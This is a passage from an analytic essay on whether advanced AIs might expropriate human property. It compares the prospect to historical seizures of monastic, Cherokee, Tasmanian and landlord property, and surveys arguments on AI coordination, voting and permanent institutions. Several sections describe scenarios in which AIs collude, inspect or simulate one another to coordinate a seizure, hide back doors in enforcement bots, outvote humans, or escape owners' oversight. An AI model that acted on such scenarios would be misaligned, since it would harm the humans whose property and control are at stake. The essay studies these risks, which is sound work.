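In each case the later victims had good reason to fear they would be next, but they did not prevent the first seizure. The English Act of 1536 closed only monasteries with incomes below £200 a year and praised the large ones for their piety. The abbots in the House of Lords did not stop it. Peasants in Russia and China even welcomed the seizures that came before their own.

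AIs might see further ahead than the abbots did, and they would know this history. But the table is not a fair sample, because it leaves out places such as Taiwan, where the seizures did not spread beyond the landlords.

Filan also worried that if one AI started expropriating property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of starting, but with 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one starts is 39%. This is the same calculation as Caplan's, with AIs in place of generations. Assadi called Filan's concern "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. The risk would depend on whether a single AI could do much damage before the others stopped it.

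### The Cherokees and the Tasmanians

Some writers on AI risk compare humans encountering AIs to less technologically advanced peoples encountering Europeans. Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. When Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture, an adviser persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

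These examples follow the same pattern as Egypt's waqfs. Conquerors spared local rulers who could help them govern and farmers they could tax. Humans who live on income from property might provide fast minds with neither help in governing nor tax revenue.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi, because they lost their land despite having treaties with the United States. He attributes this to a change of policy. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up intensive farming so they would need much less land, and the government would buy the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Andrew Jackson, president from 1829, abandoned that policy. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out, and thinks the decision was a mistake even in selfish terms, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises.

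The break between the two presidents was less sharp than this suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia it would buy the Native American land within the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The next year Jefferson wrote privately that debts to government trading posts would encourage Native Americans to give up land. Jackson inherited a promise to Georgia that conflicted with the treaties.

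The Cherokees had done most of what Jefferson asked. They farmed, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and published a newspaper. Georgia then extended its laws over their territory and barred them from testifying against white people in court. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there, but that same year Georgia gave out Cherokee land by lottery. A small group without authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty agreeing to removal in 1835. Soldiers drove out about 16,000 people in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 died.

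Assadi is right that breaking promises had consequences for the United States. The Seminoles of Florida fought removal for seven years, in a war that cost the country at least $30 million. But the seizures did not noticeably weaken white Americans' confidence in their own titles. Settlers and investors put large sums into land taken from south-eastern tribes, much of which became highly profitable for growing cotton. Race clearly separated them from the owners at risk, so they had little fear of being next. This is the strongest evidence for Filan's objection, although the division he has in mind is between useful and useless owners.

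Assadi thinks Tasmania is the most plausible case where taking everything served the takers' interests. The island had been cut off for about 12,000 years, and he argues that its small population gradually lost many technologies, perhaps even the ability to start new fires, though the claim about fire is disputed. He says British settlers could not have negotiated because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He expects AIs and humans to fare better because they would start out under the same property system.

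The claim about negotiation is doubtful. Fighting in Tasmania grew worse in the 1820s as settlers turned hunting grounds into sheep pasture. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent more than 2,000 men across the island. They captured two people. George Augustus Robinson, a former builder, achieved far more by talking. With Aboriginal guides, he persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that they surrendered under a verbal agreement, which the colony then broke. About 200 went to Flinders Island, where most died, largely from disease. Arthur later said the British had made a fatal error by not making a treaty when they first settled. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in the state, many of them descended from women who lived with sealers on nearby islands.

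Negotiation was therefore possible in Tasmania, but the settlers had little reason to keep their word once they no longer feared attack. Assadi would answer that the Tasmanians had never been part of the settlers' economy. But the Cherokees were at least partly integrated into the economy of the settlers around them, and they were still forced off their land.

### Ants and ice-cream sellers

Filan suggested that the gap between AIs and humans might come to resemble the gap between humans and animals, whose interests most people ignore. Assadi replied with an argument from the writer Katja Grace that ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but nobody can explain an offer of wages to an ant, whereas AIs will be able to talk to people.

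Filan thought AIs might develop a way of cooperating that humans could no more understand than ants can understand wages. Assadi pointed out that a similar gap already exists between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon does not take the man's cart, even though he may never understand how the company organises itself.

The comparison between Amazon and the ice-cream seller leaves out the police. Amazon does not control the government, which would prosecute it for theft. The seller's safety is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the stronger party also ran the courts.

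### Democratic governments

Much therefore depends on who controls the state. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government can carry people safely through the arrival of advanced AI. They compare pessimists with Marx, who expected capitalism to end in crisis and did not foresee the welfare state.

One pessimistic argument is that a government that relies on taxes from AI will neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil themselves and need few people to extract it. If citizens own the AIs, the government still depends on those citizens for revenue, and they could threaten to stop production. Goldstein and Salib also argue that even a single company that owned all the AI would still be subject to the voters' power, because a majority could easily expropriate it.

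That last point is more reassuring for people in general than for owners. Democracies have often treated small groups of owners harshly. British governments taxed the largest estates at 80%, and Weimar Germany let inflation wipe out its bondholders. Human property would be safer from voters if millions of people owned it.

Who could vote would also matter. Goldstein and Salib warn that AIs could outnumber human voters, because making an AI is cheap and its maker can shape its preferences. In the extreme case, whoever bought the most computing power would win the election. They suggest capping AIs' total share of the vote, limiting how fast AIs reproduce or denying the vote to AIs that only do what their owners want. A constitution could also put some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking, as the US Bill of Rights does.

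Constitutional limits last as long as enough powerful people support them. Britain's House of Lords kept its veto until 1911, by which time landowners had lost their economic dominance. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) expects human owners to lose theirs too. If AIs came to own most of the wealth, a cap on AI votes would face the same pressure as the Lords' veto did.

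In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman is optimistic about democracies but not about dictatorships. If wealth rose several hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same share, even people with no property would be hundreds of times richer than people are today. But dictators have historically needed citizens to fill their armies, staff their police and pay taxes. Once machines do all this, that need no longer restrains dictators from seizing citizens' property or even killing them.

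The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that rulers might keep the rule of law to protect themselves. Shulman agreed, but added that the outcome could depend on decisions built into the machines early on. For example, automated police might obey only a president, or also answer to a parliament or a wider electorate. He thought the right to emigrate would protect people a good deal, because even a nasty regime may not lose much by letting them go. That right would protect their property only if they could take it with them.

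### Institutions that never change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could make arrangements such as trusts and endowments last for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and disagree about what the founders meant. Founders of waqfs wanted permanence but had to rely on a deed and a judge. An institution run by AIs could store an exact record of its goals, or even a copy of a mind that understood them, and consult it whenever a dispute arose. It could also keep backups in many places and use loyal AIs to enforce its rules.

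Goldstein and Salib object that the argument assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. Elections and the separation of powers are meant to prevent one, and it is unclear why people with different values would agree to create it.

If such an institution did emerge, a constant yearly rate of loss would misrepresent the risk to owners. Suppose it had a 60% chance of permanently protecting human property and a 40% chance of permanently abolishing it. Each owner would then have a 60% chance of still having their property after 1,000 years, compared with 0.7% at a constant risk of 0.5% a year. Nearly all the risk would come while people were still deciding what to make permanent. Owners who lost their property then would also have no later ruler to return it, as Bayezid II returned confiscated land.

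On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman explains why a society cannot last long if it occasionally falls into a state it cannot recover from. His example is a democracy in which one election cycle in fifty produces a dictator who programs AI police to keep him in power forever. With elections every four years, the risk is about 0.5% a year, and half of such democracies would become dictatorships within 137 years.

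He applies the same reasoning to property. If fast minds expropriated humans once every thousand subjective years, it could happen within a calendar year. He sees an advantage in this, because people neglect dangers that are centuries away, but a danger due next year would give them a strong reason to build very stable institutions first, such as a treaty against war with weapons of mass destruction.

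This gives humans a good reason to want such institutions, but they would have to create them at human speed. AIs have a weaker reason, because a war would endanger them but they might gain from an expropriation.

The fear of being next, on which Assadi's argument depends, is also hard to reconcile with permanent institutions. If AIs could make unbreakable promises, they could agree to take human property and never touch each other's, so none would have to fear being next. If they could not, Assadi's argument would keep its force, but their institutions would be less stable. An owner who relies on both arguments is assuming that AIs would be reliable towards humans even though they could not trust each other.

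### Better coordination and slower owners

Past coalitions against owners often had trouble keeping plans secret and agreeing on how to divide the proceeds. AIs might avoid these problems by inspecting each other's programs, or by simulating possible partners to see whether they would cheat.

Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people but doubts that they could act as one. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to strike a bargain if they have private information or cannot bind their future selves, and neural networks are too opaque for anyone to prove what they will do. Two sides could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one side might hide a back door in it. He accepts that his argument fails if a single AI quickly overtakes everyone else, because it would need no partners. He puts the chance of an explosion of self-improvement in AI software at 5–10%.

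Better coordination would help defenders of the property system as well as attackers. AI owners who wanted to keep the system could detect a plot sooner and agree more easily on how to punish the plotters. There is little historical evidence about which side would gain more.

In either case, human owners would find it hard to take part. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would experience eleven months while a person slept for eight hours. Even short notice of a new rule would give them decades of their own time to find a way around it, which is the same problem that slow courts would cause.

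Human owners could hire a fast agent to manage their property, but agents have often served themselves, as some waqf managers in Bursa did. An owner who checked a fast agent's accounts once a calendar year would leave it unsupervised for 1,000 subjective years at a time. Having several independent AIs audit one another would be safer, provided they did not collude.

Rules can also ruin owners without taking away their title. If AIs had enough votes, they might tax land at the rent a data centre could pay, and people could no longer afford to keep their homes. AIs that owned land would have to pay the tax too, which gives them some reason to oppose it, but those that used their land intensively could afford it far more easily than human homeowners could.

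### If human property survives

Trammell and Patel (2025) assume that property is secure and ask who would own it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless something interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. If a rich man keeps buying hammers, there are eventually too few workers to use them, so hammers become less valuable and labor more valuable. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, this limit disappears. Patel expects the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up controlling the galaxies.

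*Dos Capital* objects that property rights would be unlikely to stay meaningful or last long in such a world. A reply to the LessWrong post *On Owning Galaxies* defends the assumption only as one scenario among many. Its author accepts that nobody will own anything if AI turns out hostile, but sees a strong possibility that AIs will keep following their makers' specifications, in which case nothing would automatically redistribute wealth.

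Even in that scenario, owners would face a political risk from other humans. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) examines two of the essay's claims: that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is then almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (June 2026), Trammell and Ho sort the main proposals for sharing the gains with everyone, including people who enter the transition with few savings.

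For a large owner, such a tax could matter as much as seizure. After 35 years, a yearly tax of 2% on capital would leave a fortune about half the size it would otherwise have been. Whether to count this as a loss depends on whose claims we want to track. The tax would shrink the fortunes of a few people, but it could give everyone else property for the first time.

### Which past owners humans would resemble

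Monks had much in common with the humans in Hanson's scenario. They were a small minority with a large share of the country's wealth, and other people increasingly doubted that they gave anything useful in return. Few monks or nuns could resist when the government changed its policy. But they held their wealth as corporations whose lands officials could list in a single survey, while billions of people would own many kinds of assets under many governments. The monasteries' property also mattered to a king who was short of money, whereas fast minds might be so rich that human property would hardly be worth taking.

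Absentee landlords are a closer economic parallel. They lived far from the land, did none of the work and relied on courts to collect their rent. Japan's reformers treated them more harshly than landlords who lived in the village. Human owners would be safer in one respect, because AIs could build new factories instead of seizing old ones, whereas tenants wanted the fields they farmed and nobody could make more of them. AIs would still compete with people for land and energy, though. Human owners who lost their property might also be worse off than the landlords, who could find work or marry into families that had kept their money, because people might no longer be able to sell their labor.

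Foreign bondholders had no vote in the countries that owed them money, and usually no way to seize assets there. They still did much better than landlords or monks, because governments wanted to borrow again. Humans would have similar bargaining power while they owned most of the capital that AIs needed, but would lose it as AIs built up savings and could borrow from each other. Bondholders also had governments at home that sometimes pressed their claims, in a few cases with warships, whereas humans would have no comparable power outside the AI economy to press theirs.

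Pensioners offer the most hopeful comparison. They do not work, and younger people could outvote them and take their savings, but rich democracies rarely attempt this. Workers expect to grow old, care about their parents and would find it hard to organise such a seizure, and pensioners vote in large numbers. AIs, however, will not grow into humans and may not become attached to them. Assadi was wary of relying on this comparison because human societies have special norms about the old. The comparison suits Hanson's emulations better, since they come from human minds, remember human families and expect to retire.

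The best comparison would probably change as the human share of wealth fell. At first people would resemble foreign bondholders, with capital that the new economy wanted. Later they would look more like absentee landlords, unless AIs also expected to live on their savings. How much landlords lost in land reforms depended heavily on their political influence at the time. Landlords in Taiwan had almost none, while Irish landlords in 1903 still had powerful allies in the British Parliament and got far better terms.
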